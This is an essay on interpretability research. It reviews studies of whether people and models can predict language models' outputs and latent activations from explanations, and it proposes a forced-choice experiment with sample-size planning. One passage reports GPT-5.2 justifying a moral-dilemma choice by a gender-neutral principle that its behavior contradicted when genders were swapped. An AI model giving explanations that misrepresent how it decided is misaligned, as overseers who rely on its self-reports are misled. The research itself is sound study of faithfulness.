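κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if each rater kept the same share of yes answers but assigned them at random. The figures for two people imply a pₑ of about 0.62, so much of their 80.7% agreement could arise by chance. Neither difference between the columns is statistically significant. Lasy and colleagues conclude that the model is a reasonable substitute for human raters, but acknowledge that the study was small.

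The paper doesn't report how often people's answers matched the router's actual choices, which would have tested the explanations themselves. The model's F1 at this layer was only about 0.46, compared with 0.26 for always answering yes. Since people agreed with the model on 86% of passages, they probably made many of the same mistakes.

*C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a prediction experiment. Three people recruited from a university studied passages that activate a latent in Gemma 2 and wrote an explanation of the latent in up to 30 words. They then read 15 new passages and marked the ones they expected to activate it. Each person did this for 30 latents, making 450 predictions.

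The participants' answers matched those of the language model GPT-5-mini 97.3% of the time, but Jin and colleagues don't report how often the participants were correct. GPT-5-mini's average accuracy was about 92% for the two types of sparse autoencoder the latents came from. If it did equally well on these 30 latents, the participants must have been right between 89% and 95% of the time. But they had written the explanations themselves and could rely on their memory of the passages, so the experiment doesn't show whether someone who had read only the explanation could have made the same predictions.

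The three participants made 1,350 predictions in total, about 1% of the number of responses in the 2023 vision dataset. There seems to be no larger experiment in which recruited people predicted the activations of a language model's latents. Cost is unlikely to be the only reason. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) used crowd workers to evaluate explanations of neurons in vision models, and reduced the estimated cost from $108,000 to $720 with more efficient methods, including a better choice of which images to show.

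## 2020 to 2026: can people predict a model from its own account of itself?

Researchers have tested more people on explanations of a language model's answers than on explanations of its latents. In the experiments on answers, participants predict a readable output, such as "yes" or "no", instead of a unit's activation. The model itself often wrote the explanation. People already read such texts to check what a model is doing, so it matters whether the texts let them predict what it will do.

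### Explanations of small classifiers

Hase and Bansal set the pattern for these experiments in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, before models commonly wrote their own explanations. They used neural networks that either judged whether a movie review excerpt was positive or negative, or predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Software explained the networks' decisions in five ways. For example, LIME approximates the network's behavior near one input with a weighted sum, and shows the user the five words or attributes it selects, with their weights. The prototype method shows the most similar case the network has learned.

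The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. In the forward simulation test, they:

1. studied 16 examples with the network's predictions but no explanations
2. predicted the network's output for 16 or 32 new inputs
3. studied the same 16 examples again, now with explanations
4. predicted the output for the same new inputs again

Participants never saw an explanation for an input whose output they had to predict, because a LIME explanation includes the network's predicted probability, which would give away the answer. Hase and Bansal balanced the inputs that the network got right and wrong, so a participant who always gave the true label would score only about 50%. Participants had to answer every question, because otherwise an explanation that helps with only a few easy cases could look better than it is.

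In the counterfactual simulation test, participants saw an input, the network's output and an explanation of that output. They then predicted the network's output for an edited version of the input.

Few of the explanations clearly helped. LIME raised accuracy on the census data by 11.3 percentage points (p = 0.014), from a baseline that averaged 70.7%, but by only 1.0 point on the reviews. Prototypes raised accuracy in the counterfactual test by 9.5 points (p = 0.032), from a baseline of 63.1%. The other 18 comparisons were not significant. About one false positive is expected in 20 comparisons at the 5% level, so two significant results are weak evidence. Most margins of error were around 10 points, so the experiment could have missed useful effects. Any gain may also come partly from seeing the examples a second time.

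Participants' ratings of the explanations did not seem to predict how much the explanations helped in the counterfactual test. A combination of four methods was among the highest rated, but it produced no clear improvement in either task.

### Asking a follow-up question

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) applied counterfactual simulation to language models' own explanations. Suppose a model answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would expect it to say that penguins can fly too. If the model says they can't, the explanation has misled the reader. The paper measured how often such expectations were correct, which it called precision. Precision was low and did not correlate with how plausible people found the explanations.

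Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, point out two weaknesses of this approach. It measures prediction accuracy only with the explanation, so it can't show how much the explanation helped. A reader could predict the answer to "Can sparrows fly?" without one. Some follow-up questions also depend on facts that the explanation doesn't mention. In one example, the model's explanation is that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because it weighs 2 grams and the pea 1 gram. The follow-up question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, so the reader has to guess what weight the model would give for a dollar bill.

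### What people predicted before and after reading

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) measured how accurately people predicted GPT-4's answers with and without its explanations. The 28 volunteers were all students, and most of them used language models often. They saw a yes/no question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question. They then predicted its answer to the follow-up, rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and briefly justified the prediction. In the second phase, they also saw GPT-4's explanation of its first answer, which was either step-by-step reasoning that led to the answer or a justification written after it.

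Language models wrote three sets of follow-up questions. Hong and Roth built four more sets by changing the original question, guided by the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of cooperative conversation. For example, "Do all birds fly?" became "Do some birds fly?". The table shows how often people predicted correctly on the 100 questions of each type.

| Follow-up question | Without explanation | With explanation |
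|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| Reverses an assumption | 36% | 40% |
| Adds background facts | 76% | 82% |
| Replaces a key term | 76% | 80% |
| Changes a word such as "all" or "some" | 82% | 84% |
| Overall | 61.4% | 63.4% |

The explanations raised accuracy by two percentage points, or about 14 correct answers in 700. If the two sets of answers were independent, the difference would have a standard error of about 2.6 points, so the gain could easily be due to chance. Hong and Roth conclude that explanations consistently improve predictions for people as well as models, but the results for people don't justify "consistently".

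Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38. The instructions may have contributed, because they described the text as the robot's reasoning "for the follow-up question", although it explained the answer to the first question.

People did worse than guessing when the follow-up question reversed an assumption. In one example, GPT-4 answered that Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could not replace the pins in a bowling alley, explaining that Oscars have the wrong shape and might get damaged. The follow-up asked whether they could if someone modified them to match the pins' size, shape and weight. Readers can't tell from the explanation how GPT-4 will answer under this new condition.

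### How a model judge compared

Hong and Roth gave the same task to two language models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and the stronger GPT-4.1. Explanations raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy by about 30 points on average and GPT-4.1's by about 15. These gains look far larger than the human gain, but the models could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong answer, while people always had to guess.

Overall accuracy for a judge is the share of questions it attempts multiplied by its accuracy on those questions. With GPT-4's step-by-step explanations and the follow-up questions that GPT-4 wrote, GPT-3.5 Turbo's results were:

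without explanation: 0.566 × 0.843 = 0.48

with explanation: 0.914 × 0.882 = 0.81

If the judge had attempted more questions but been no more accurate on them, it would still have reached 0.914 × 0.843 = 0.77, so 29 of the 33 points came from attempting more questions. For GPT-4.1 and GPT-4's explanations, accuracy on attempted questions changed by between −2 and +5 points, much closer to the human result. This comparison may understate what the judge learned, since the questions it attempted only after reading the explanation were probably harder.

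The judges also often disagreed with people. The weaker judge made the same prediction as people 60% of the time without explanations and 59% with them. The stronger judge agreed with people about 57% of the time on average in both phases. Random yes-or-no answers would match half the time, so neither judge was a good substitute for these participants.

### Finding the sentence that matters

Follow-up questions test whether an explanation helps people predict a model's answer. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, instead tested whether people can tell how a reasoning model uses the step-by-step text it writes before answering. Readers naturally assume that some sentences in this text lead to others. If they are wrong about which ones, they may also be wrong about how the model reached its conclusion.

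To find the true dependencies, the researchers deleted one earlier sentence, kept all the others and let the model write the target sentence again. The target sentence s_t depends on the earlier sentence s_c if and only if

M(q, s₁, …, s_{t−1}) ≉ M(q, s₁, …, s_{t−1} without s_c)

Here q is the problem, M gives the model's next sentence, and ≉ means the two sentences differ in meaning. The model always chose its most probable next token, so random variation could not change the sentence. Another language model rated how similar the old and new sentences were. The researchers counted ratings of 2 or lower as a change and ratings of 8 or higher as no change, and excluded the ratings in between. They checked 200 of these judgments by hand and agreed with all of them.

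They applied this method to texts that DeepSeek-R1 and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 wrote while solving 15 school mathematics problems. Each question in the human experiment showed a problem, the reasoning up to the target sentence, and four marked sentences. Participants had to pick the marked sentence whose removal would change the target. As a hint, they saw the beginning of the sentence the model wrote after the deletion.

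In one question, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct answer is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", although another option restates the problem, including the 60 metres. Without the "Hmm" sentence, the model continues with "So first, maybe I should find".

The 80 participants came from Prolific, had at least a bachelor's degree and spoke English as their first language. Each answered 50 questions in about an hour, with bonuses of up to £5 for high scores. They were right 29.0% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Individual scores ranged from 12% to 48%. Neither a technical education nor familiarity with reasoning texts made a significant difference, and people who took longer over a question were no more likely to get it right.

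The average combines very different scores for the two models. People scored 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's texts and 20.9% on Qwen 3's, which is below chance. On Qwen 3's texts, participants tended to favor sentences that had no effect, rather than just guessing.

On 25 of the 50 questions, at least half of the participants chose the same answer. This majority answer was correct on 10 of the 25, or 40%. The paper's abstract gives 42%, but that would be 10.5 questions, and the introduction, results and discussion all give 40%. Levy and colleagues call the consensus "a shared illusion", which is a little too strong, because people seem to share some correct intuitions, though too few to rely on. When Levy and colleagues required only 30% agreement, the most popular answer was also right 40% of the time. If this covers all 50 questions, 20 answers were correct, and guessing would do at least that well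 only about 1.4% of the time.

### Does deleting one sentence reveal what a model relied on?

Participants had to say which deletion would change the next sentence, and the researchers found the correct answers by making the deletions. The answer key is therefore sound for that question, so the low scores aren't the result of a poor key. But when people talk about a sentence's role in the reasoning, they may mean something other than the effect of deleting it.

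The test can count an answer as wrong even when participants pick a fact that the calculation clearly needs, because the fact also appears elsewhere. In another question, Charleston has four times as many sheep as Seattle, which has 20. The target sentence says that Charleston has 4 multiplied by 20. Most participants chose the sentence saying that Charleston has four times as many sheep as Seattle. The model had repeated this just before the target, and the problem states it too, so deleting one copy changed nothing. The correct answer was "Seattle has 20 sheep."

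The definition also leaves out the sentence right before the target. Levy and colleagues explain that if they deleted it, the model would write it again. But in ordinary writing, a sentence often depends most on the one before it.

A deletion can also change the form of a sentence without changing the reasoning. One target reads "So, 16 divided by 4 is 4." After the deletion, the model begins to calculate 25% of 16, which is the same quantity. The experiment still counts this as a dependency. The researchers didn't test which sentences affected the final answer.

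Always choosing the most probable token can also hide large effects and exaggerate small ones. Suppose a model will either check its work or state the total. A deletion that lowers the probability of checking from 51% to 49% changes the sentence, while one that lowers it from 95% to 55% doesn't, although its effect on the probability is 20 times as large. Some of the surprising dependencies could come from near-ties. For instance, deleting "Okay, let's see." from the start of one text changed a sentence seventeen sentences later from "Wait, is that right?" to a statement of the total. Measuring the change in the original sentence's probability would show whether the opening words mattered much.

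These objections leave a narrower conclusion, that readers who see a reasoning text can't reliably predict what the model would write if one sentence were missing, even with a hint. They may still understand the arithmetic perfectly well. The result also doesn't show whether the readers or the texts are at fault. If a capable predictor also scored 29% on these questions, the texts might not contain the information needed, whereas a score of 80% would mean that people were overlooking it. Levy and colleagues don't report this comparison. They also don't report how well people do on texts written by other people, which would be needed to show that models use language in an unusually foreign way.

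### Normalized Simulatability Gain

Mayne and colleagues used capable predictors on a different task. They argue that a faithful explanation, one that correctly describes how a model decides, should help an observer predict the model's answers to similar questions. They converted data into short descriptions, such as a profile of a heart patient, and asked 18 models for a yes/no decision and an explanation. Five language models, four of them among the 18, then predicted the same model's decision for a second profile, once without the explanation and once with it. The second profile usually differed from the first in one or two attributes.

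A predictor that already does well without explanations has little room to improve, so the researchers divide the improvement by the largest one possible:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG) is the net share of predictors' errors that explanations remove. For the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3, explanations raised the predictors' average accuracy from 71.18% to 81.44%. That is a gain of 10.26 points out of a possible 28.82, so the NSG is 35.6%. An NSG of 0 means no improvement, and a negative value means that the explanations made predictions worse.

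All 18 models had positive scores, from 11.0% to 36.5%. None could be expected to reach 100%, because models don't always give the same answer to the same question. Even predicting Qwen 3's most likely answer to every question would give a score of only 77.8%.

Scores varied more between topics than between models. The average was 42.8% for diabetes cases but 6.0% for moral dilemmas about whom a car should hit. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to drive straight on and kill four men rather than swerve into four women. It explained that it would "follow the principle of not taking active measures" and presented the choice as independent of gender. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve into the men.

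Mayne and colleagues call 5–15% of explanations "highly misleading" because all five predictors were wrong after reading them. The label implies that the explanation caused the error, but a predictor might have been wrong about some of these cases without the explanation.

### What the gain consists of

A positive gain shows that an explanation contains useful information, but not that the model has reported its own reasoning. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each explanation with one from another family's model that had given the same answer. The NSG fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for GPT-5 models and from 35.0% to 33.2% for Gemma 3 models. In all five families, the replacement explanations kept about nine-tenths of the gain.

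The remainder was statistically significant in every family, and Mayne and colleagues take it as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But most of the gain seems to come from learning how a sensible model would decide such a case. The explanations could still be true, since two models that use the same criteria could accurately explain each other's decisions.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) found a similar pattern when models answered questions about a passage. A judge predicted the exact wording of a model's next answer. Llama 3's step-by-step reasoning raised the judge's accuracy by 24.0 points for Llama 3 itself and by an average of 18.2 points for other models. Explanations written after the answer raised it by only 3 to 4 points. Mayne and colleagues found the opposite for the Qwen 3 models, whose short explanations were more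 useful than reasoning texts over five times as long.

Without explanations, predictors often expected a model to change its answer when it didn't. Qwen 3, used as a predictor, made this mistake 38.8% of the time without explanations and 20.4% of the time with them. Some of the gain may therefore come from a change of criterion, as in a yes/no task. A predictor can improve by expecting changes less often, without understanding why the model decided as it did.

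Better predictors also gained less from the explanations. Qwen 3's accuracy as a predictor rose from 65.0% to 76.9%, while Gemini 3 Flash's rose only from 79.4% to 84.2%. Dividing each gain by the possible improvement reduces the difference but doesn't remove it, giving an NSG of 34% for Qwen 3 and 23% for Gemini 3 Flash. The score therefore depends on the predictor as well as the explanation. None of the predictors were people.

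### Why models are unusual readers

Models may be good at predicting other models for reasons unrelated to explanations. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict the output of text classifiers, such as one that infers a person's profession from a biography. The classifier got half of the test cases wrong, so always giving the true label would score 50%. Yet on several datasets the predictors scored above 70% when given only the task and the category names. They must therefore have given the same wrong answer as the classifier in at least 40% of the cases it got wrong.

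A person may not share those mistakes. Explanations changed the predictions only slightly, and Poché and colleagues suggest that the predictors mostly solved the classification task themselves. They tested models with up to 15 billion parameters that did not reason before answering, so larger models might use explanations more.

Replacing the category names with labels such as "Class_0" prevented this shortcut but created another. An "explanation" that merely linked Class_0 to the word "surgeon" outscored all the real explanation methods. From it, the predictors could learn what the hidden label meant, but not how the classifier decides. Hase and Bansal had separated explanations from test cases to keep answers from leaking, but that doesn't prevent this leak, because the same labels appear in both.

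Researchers still use models in place of human readers because human participants are expensive. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains a model on explanations and uses that model's accuracy to estimate how useful the explanations are to people. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, reward a model when another model can predict its answers from its reasoning. This improved predictions on general follow-up questions by about two points. The reward depends only on a model's predictions, so it doesn't ensure that people will find the reasoning easier to use.

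### Information, understanding and confidence

An explanation can contain information that people don't extract, and people can believe they have understood it when they haven't, so researchers need to measure these things separately. If any predictor does better with a text than without it, and leaks and changes of criterion can't explain the improvement, the text contains useful information. A predictor's failure to improve is much weaker evidence, because a better predictor might succeed. Researchers have to compare people's predictions with and without the text to find out what people extract, and also compare people's confidence with their accuracy to find out whether they know how much they have understood.

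Mayne and colleagues' results are good evidence that models' explanations contain information. The best evidence that people can use this information is the two-point gain that Hong and Roth measured, and the true gain could be zero. The difference between these results doesn't show how much people miss, because the studies used different explanations. Mayne and colleagues' predictors read newer models' explanations of decisions about structured profiles, while Hong and Roth's volunteers read GPT-4's explanations of general-knowledge answers. Measuring the gap between people and models would require an experiment that gives both the same explanations and the same forced choices.

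The evidence about confidence is more direct, because it comes from the same people who made the predictions. Hong and Roth's volunteers became much more confident but hardly more accurate. In the experiment by Levy and colleagues, participants' expected performance did not correlate significantly with their actual performance (rank correlation −0.09). People had also felt most confident about one of the vision models they understood least.

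An explanation can lead people to change a correct prediction to a wrong one. Hong and Roth describe volunteers who first predicted correctly with a simple rule, such as expecting the same answer again, then changed their minds because of a convincing detail in the explanation. One volunteer saw that the explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and inferred that GPT-4 would consider police officers to be in danger. The comparison sounded relevant but did not determine GPT-4's answer.

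## How to design such an experiment for text explanations

This section proposes an experiment that no one has yet run. A large group of recruited people would read written explanations of units in a language model, then choose which of two new passages activates each unit more strongly. The design keeps the forced choice from the vision experiments, but much of the rest has to change.

### What doesn't carry over from images

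Reading a passage takes longer than looking at a photograph, so a text experiment has to show fewer examples per trial than the vision task, which showed 18 reference images. Eighteen passages of 25 words come to 450 words, which would take almost two minutes to read at 240 words a minute, and the participant would still have to read the queries. A text trial can include perhaps eight examples.

A unit in a language model also has a separate activation at every token, which depends on the context. The word "bank" may activate a unit in a sentence about loans but not in one about rivers. The experimenter therefore has to define what counts as the response to a passage. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) avoids this problem by studying features that have a single activation for a whole passage of 128 tokens. Most sparse autoencoders work token by token, so for their latents it is clearer to mark one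 word in each passage and ask which marked word produces the higher activation. If a word consists of several tokens, the experimenter can use the highest of their activations.

Models such as GPT-2 process text from left to right, so text after the marked word can't affect the unit's activation on that word, but it can influence a reader. If every passage ends at the marked word, the participant has the same context as the unit. The mark is also always at the end, so its position can't reveal the answer, as it did in some of the automatic tests that Chen examined.

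People can also guess the answer from a passage's topic or length, or from their own assumptions about language. Someone who knows nothing about a unit may expect it to respond to the more emotional passage or the one with the rarer word.

Written explanations can share words with a query, which gives people a clue that images don't. Given "turning down an offer", people may choose a passage just because it contains "offer". Such words should appear in both passages or in neither.

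### One trial

Suppose a latent responds when someone turns down an offer, and a language model has explained it as "turning down an offer". The experimenter fixes this wording before choosing any queries. A participant sees the explanation and two passages:

1. After two weeks of talks, the club offered Ben a coaching job, but he **declined**
2. After two weeks of talks, the club offered Ben a coaching job, and he **accepted**

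Participants choose which bold word activates the unit more. The passages have the same topic and length, and each ends with its bold word. In this invented example, the activation is 7.4 at "declined" and 0.3 at "accepted", so "declined" is the correct answer.

A language model can produce pairs like this by editing passages. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) includes instructions for removing one described feature from a document while preserving its meaning, length, tone and topic. The experimenter would have to run the network on every edited passage and record the unit's activation, because an edit may remove the feature for a reader without changing the activation.

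The experimenter should build at least half of the pairs from natural passages that activate the unit, whatever they are about, because pairs edited to fit an explanation can't show what else activates it. Each of these passages needs a partner of similar length and topic that doesn't activate the unit. Before recruiting participants, the experimenter should also check whether simple rules, such as choosing the passage with the rarer word, can find the correct passages. If a rule scores well above 50%, the pairs need better matching.

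Participants choose a passage and rate their confidence from 1 to 3. They see each unit only once, in random order, and the correct passage comes first in half of the trials. They get no feedback after the practice trials. Feedback was harmless in the vision experiments, but here some explanations will be deliberately useless, and participants who found this out might stop reading them.

### Five conditions

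Each unit appears in five conditions, with different participants seeing it in each:

- no explanation
- the real explanation
- another unit's explanation
- eight exemplars
- eight exemplars and the real explanation

Accuracy without an explanation is the actual chance level.

Showing participants another unit's explanation controls for the effect of reading any explanation at all. Even an irrelevant sentence may make people more attentive, or it may mislead them. Experimenters can swap explanations between pairs of units, so that both conditions use the same sentences and differ only in which unit each sentence accompanies. The difference in people's performance with the real and swapped explanations then measures how much the content of an explanation helps them predict its unit.

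Exemplars show whether people can recognise the unit's pattern without a description. They should include both weak and strong activations, but no inactive examples, because trials with uninformative photographs showed that people can sometimes answer correctly by ruling out the query that resembles the inactive examples. If people are accurate with exemplars alone but not with the real explanation, the unit is clear enough and the explanation is at fault.

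The final condition shows what the sentence adds for someone who can already see examples. The sentence may add nothing if people have already found the pattern, or it may lower accuracy if they trust a false sentence more than their own reading of the examples. This matters because websites such as Neuronpedia show explanations and examples together.

The table gives invented accuracies for four situations. Its last column is for units whose function the experimenter has planted and explained correctly.

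| Situation | None | Other unit's explanation | Real explanation | Exemplars | Exemplars and explanation | Planted units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good explanation | 52% | 51% | 84% | 82% | 88% | 95% |
| Bad explanation of a clear unit | 52% | 51% | 54% | 82% | 78% | 95% |
| Uninterpretable unit | 52% | 51% | 54% | 55% | 55% | 95% |
| Confused readers | 52% | 51% | 54% | 55% | 55% | 60% |

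The last two situations differ only in the results on the planted units. Without those units, an experimenter couldn't tell whether the other units were impossible to understand or the participants had misunderstood the task. A verdict of "uninterpretable" is also provisional, because a better explanation might still raise accuracy. Some patterns are hard to spot in eight examples but easy to apply once somebody has described them.

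### Difficulty and near misses

People understood vision units much less well when the queries were less extreme, so a text experiment should include several levels of activation. These levels should be defined as fractions of the unit's highest recorded activation, which are easier to compare than percentiles over all tokens. Percentiles work poorly because most latents are at zero almost everywhere. An easy pair could have one passage above 80% of the maximum and one at zero, and a medium pair could have one at about 50% and one at zero. In a hard pair, both passages activate the unit, one at about 50% and the other at about 15%, so people have to predict how strongly it responds. Many explanations mention only what a unit responds to, so people may do no better than chance on hard pairs even when the explanation is true.

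Activation strength alone doesn't reveal when an explanation is too broad. Oikarinen and colleagues give the example of a neuron that responds to pets. Every input that activates it fits the explanation "animals", so only an inactive input that also fits, such as a bear, can expose the mistake. The explanation "dogs" is too narrow, but every dog activates the neuron, so only an activating input that isn't a dog, such as a cat, can show the problem.

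A forced-choice experiment needs a different kind of pair to detect each kind of mistake in an explanation. The table shows how a careful reader would respond given each of three explanations, if the unit responds to turning down an offer.

| Higher activation | Lower activation | "Turning down an offer" (true) | "Refusing anything" (too broad) | "Turning down a job" (too narrow) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
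| The club offered Ben a job, but he **declined** | The club offered Ben a job, and he **accepted** | correct | correct | correct |
| The club offered Ben a job, but he **declined** | Ben asked the club for a job, but it **refused** | correct | guess | correct |
| The hosts offered Ben soup, but he **declined** | The hosts offered Ben soup, and he **accepted** | correct | correct | guess |

Readers of all three explanations get a perfect score on the ordinary pair in the first row. Readers of the broad explanation drop to 50% on pairs like the one in the second row, and readers of the narrow explanation drop to 50% on pairs like the one in the third. An explanation that is simply false can push readers below 50%.

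An experimenter who chooses near misses by searching for passages on which the tested explanation fails will find some for almost any explanation, and a low score on those pairs won't show how common such passages are. It is fairer to write a broader and a narrower rival explanation in advance and choose pairs on which the explanations disagree, without checking which one is right.

Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2022) used this idea to compare nine language models in *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments*. They asked 100 native English speakers which of two sentences they were more likely to encounter. When the sentences were paired at random, the models mostly preferred the same one and did not differ significantly in how well they predicted people's choices. When the researchers chose pairs on which two models strongly disagreed, many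 differences appeared. The proposed experiment compares rival explanations instead of rival models, and uses the network's activations to determine which explanation was right.

Pairs chosen for disagreement are not typical, so the experimenter also has to report how often each kind of mistake occurs in ordinary text. Estimating this requires a random sample of passages that fit the explanation and another of passages that activate the unit, as in Huang and colleagues' measurements of precision and recall.

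### Units with a planted function

Nobody knows the true explanation for a real unit, so if people do badly with the best available explanation, it is hard to tell why. Planted units solve this because the experimenter writes the rule that determines their activations. If people who read the true rule still do badly, the problem is with the task or the participants.

A ready source of such rules is a benchmark by Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023), in *FIND*, which contains over 2,000 functions with known descriptions. They built it to test language models that write explanations. Among the functions are 140 that imitate a neuron with one concept, such as plants and botany. Each takes a word and asks the language model Vicuna-13B whether it is associated with the concept. The output is

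p₁ / (p₀ + p₁)

where p₁ is the probability that Vicuna answers "1", for associated, and p₀ the probability that it answers "0". Words that people had listed for a concept scored 0.85 on average, and words listed for other concepts scored 0.08. Another 60 functions respond to either of two concepts, such as time and winter sports, and so imitate polysemantic neurons. There are also functions with exceptions, such as one that gives a country's capital unless the country is in South America.

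Near misses matter because they can expose a description that is slightly too broad. For example, GPT-4 investigated a function for road transport by testing words it chose itself. It received 0.98 for "bus", 0.13 for "train" and almost zero for "boat", and concluded that the function responds to "ground transportation vehicles". That description is slightly too broad because it also covers trains. In the benchmark's own test, a judge picks which of three words fits the description, and the other two words come from unrelated functions. A judge who reads "ground transportation vehicles" will pick "bus" over "skiing", but would have to guess between "bus" and "train".

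Schwettmann and colleagues found their test more sensitive to small differences than asking a model to grade descriptions directly, but they acknowledge that it is lenient on descriptions that are not specific enough. The best method in their main comparison failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. That figure comes from GPT-4 in 2023, so it is a poor guide to what current models can do.

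These functions take single words, so a text experiment would have to adapt them to words in context. The experimenter should use the function's actual output as the correct answer, because Vicuna's outputs for a label like "road transport" won't always match the label. Rules that a short program can check exactly, such as "the third word of a sentence", avoid this mismatch but resemble real latents less.

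Planted units can also test the experiment. In a pilot, some participants would get the true explanation, others a version that is too broad, and others a version that is too narrow. Each flawed version should lower accuracy on the pairs designed to catch its mistake, and only on those. If it doesn't, the near misses are not working and there is no point in using them on real units.

### Changing the unit

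So far, participants have predicted what activates a unit. A second arm of the experiment tests whether they can predict what the unit does to the model's output. For a latent with direction d and activation a at token t, the experimenter can switch the latent off by replacing the layer's activations h with

h ← h − a·d

at that token and letting the rest of the network run as usual. Adding a multiple of d instead makes the latent's contribution stronger. The model then writes a continuation of, say, 15 words.

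It is better for both continuations in a trial to come from a changed model, one with the unit in question strengthened and one with a different unit strengthened, with about the same effect on the next-token probabilities. If one continuation came from the normal model, people could pick the clumsier text without reading the explanation, because a changed model may write clumsily. Each pair of continuations can then be used in two trials, with the correct answer reversed. Any general preference for one of the texts cancels out, so people without an explanation should average 50%.

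An explanation can pass the first arm and fail this one for several reasons. The rest of the network may make little use of the unit, or other units may carry the same information. The unit may also affect something other than what activates it. In the example, a unit that responds to "declined" might make the model more likely to give a reason next, with words such as "because" or "citing". Someone given the explanation "turning down an offer" would expect a continuation in which another person turns something down, and would choose wrongly. Huang and colleagues found a similar gap for neurons in GPT-2 XL.

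If "turning down an offer" fails this arm, an engineer can't use it to decide which unit to switch off, though it may still be accurate as a description of what activates the unit. The explainer should therefore write a second sentence about the unit's effect, and the experiment can test that sentence in the same five conditions. The exemplars would then be prompts with continuations from before and after the change.

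The experimenter also has to report how often the change alters the continuation. If it makes no difference for 90 of 100 prompts and participants see only the other ten, a unit with hardly any influence could seem well understood.

The token at which the change takes place also matters. Researchers usually choose the token where the latent is most active, but *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (Noël, 2026) shows that this token depends on the sparse autoencoder. Noël trained six sparse autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B from the same starting point, so each latent began as the same direction in all six. Between any two autoencoders, only 13.9% of latents were most active at the same token. When Noël switched off each latent at the token where it was most active in each autoencoder, 7.6% of the variance in the measured effects seemed to come from differences between the autoencoders on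 particular latents. When Noël used the same tokens for all six, this share fell to about zero. In a second model, it fell from 11.9% to 2.4%.

Noël measured changes in next-token probabilities, not whole continuations, but continuations start from the same probabilities. An experiment that compares sparse autoencoders should therefore fix the tokens in advance and use the same ones for each autoencoder. It should also fix the size of the intervention, because Noël found that dividing the effect by that size could reverse the result of a comparison.

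### How many answers

Suppose people are right 65% of the time in one condition and 75% in another. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% significance level, each condition needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.75 × 0.25 + 0.65 × 0.35) / 0.10² ≈ 325

answers. Here 1.96 belongs to the two-sided 5% level and 0.84 to the 80% power. The second bracket adds the variances of a single answer in the two conditions, and the denominator is the squared difference.

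This assumes that every answer is independent. Answers about the same unit are not, because some units are easier than others. With m answers per unit and an intraclass correlation (ICC), the required number grows by the factor

1 + (m − 1) × ICC

With 10 answers per unit and an ICC of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, so each condition needs about 620 answers, or 62 units. Even an ICC as small as 0.1 means that, at an average accuracy of 70%, the units' true accuracies have a standard deviation of about 14 points.

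The figure of 620 is conservative because it assumes that each condition uses different units. When the same units appear in all conditions, an easy unit raises accuracy in every condition, so its effect partly cancels out in the comparison. If a unit's accuracies in two conditions correlate at 0.5, about 455 answers are enough. It is unwise to rely on the smaller number before measuring the correlation in a pilot.

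A convenient plan is 64 units with ten pairs of passages each. That makes 640 answers per condition and 3,200 in total, which 80 people could provide by doing 40 trials each, eight per condition.

The ten pairs could include two easy, two medium and two hard pairs, two that test whether the explanation is too broad, and two that test whether it is too narrow. The plan then has enough answers to compare conditions overall, but only 128 per condition for each type of pair. To detect a 10-point difference within every type, the experimenter would need about 358 answers per condition for each type, which requires 179 units and 8,950 answers in total.

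Neither version provides enough answers to diagnose a single unit. With ten answers and a true accuracy of 75%, the standard error is 14 percentage points, and about 20 for the difference between two conditions. To see the patterns in the table of invented accuracies, the experimenter would have to average over many units or collect far more answers about a few of them.

### Why units and passages count as samples

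An experimenter who tests 64 latents usually wants to draw a conclusion about thousands of others. *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2012) describes how psychologists in this situation often treated their participants as a sample from a larger population, but mistakenly analysed the data as if the pictures or words they used were the only ones of interest. Ignoring the variation between stimuli can substantially bias the results.

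Suppose two conditions use different units and there is no real difference between the conditions' effects. With 10 answers per unit and an ICC of 0.1, the true standard error is √1.9, or 1.38, times as large as the one calculated by ignoring units. A test at the 5% level that ignores units then finds a "significant" difference about 16% of the time. Collecting more answers about the same units raises this false-positive rate, to about 55% with 100 answers per unit.

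The solution that Judd and colleagues recommend is a mixed model, which estimates the average effect of each condition together with the variation between participants and between stimuli. For correct and incorrect answers, it could take this form:

log-odds of a correct answer = condition + participant + participant × condition + unit + unit × condition + passage pair

The first term is a fixed factor, meaning the five conditions are the only ones of interest. The others are random factors, whose levels are samples from a larger population. The term "unit × condition" allows for an explanation that helps a lot with one unit and not at all with another. Pairs of passages also need a term, since a different pair for the same unit might have been easier.

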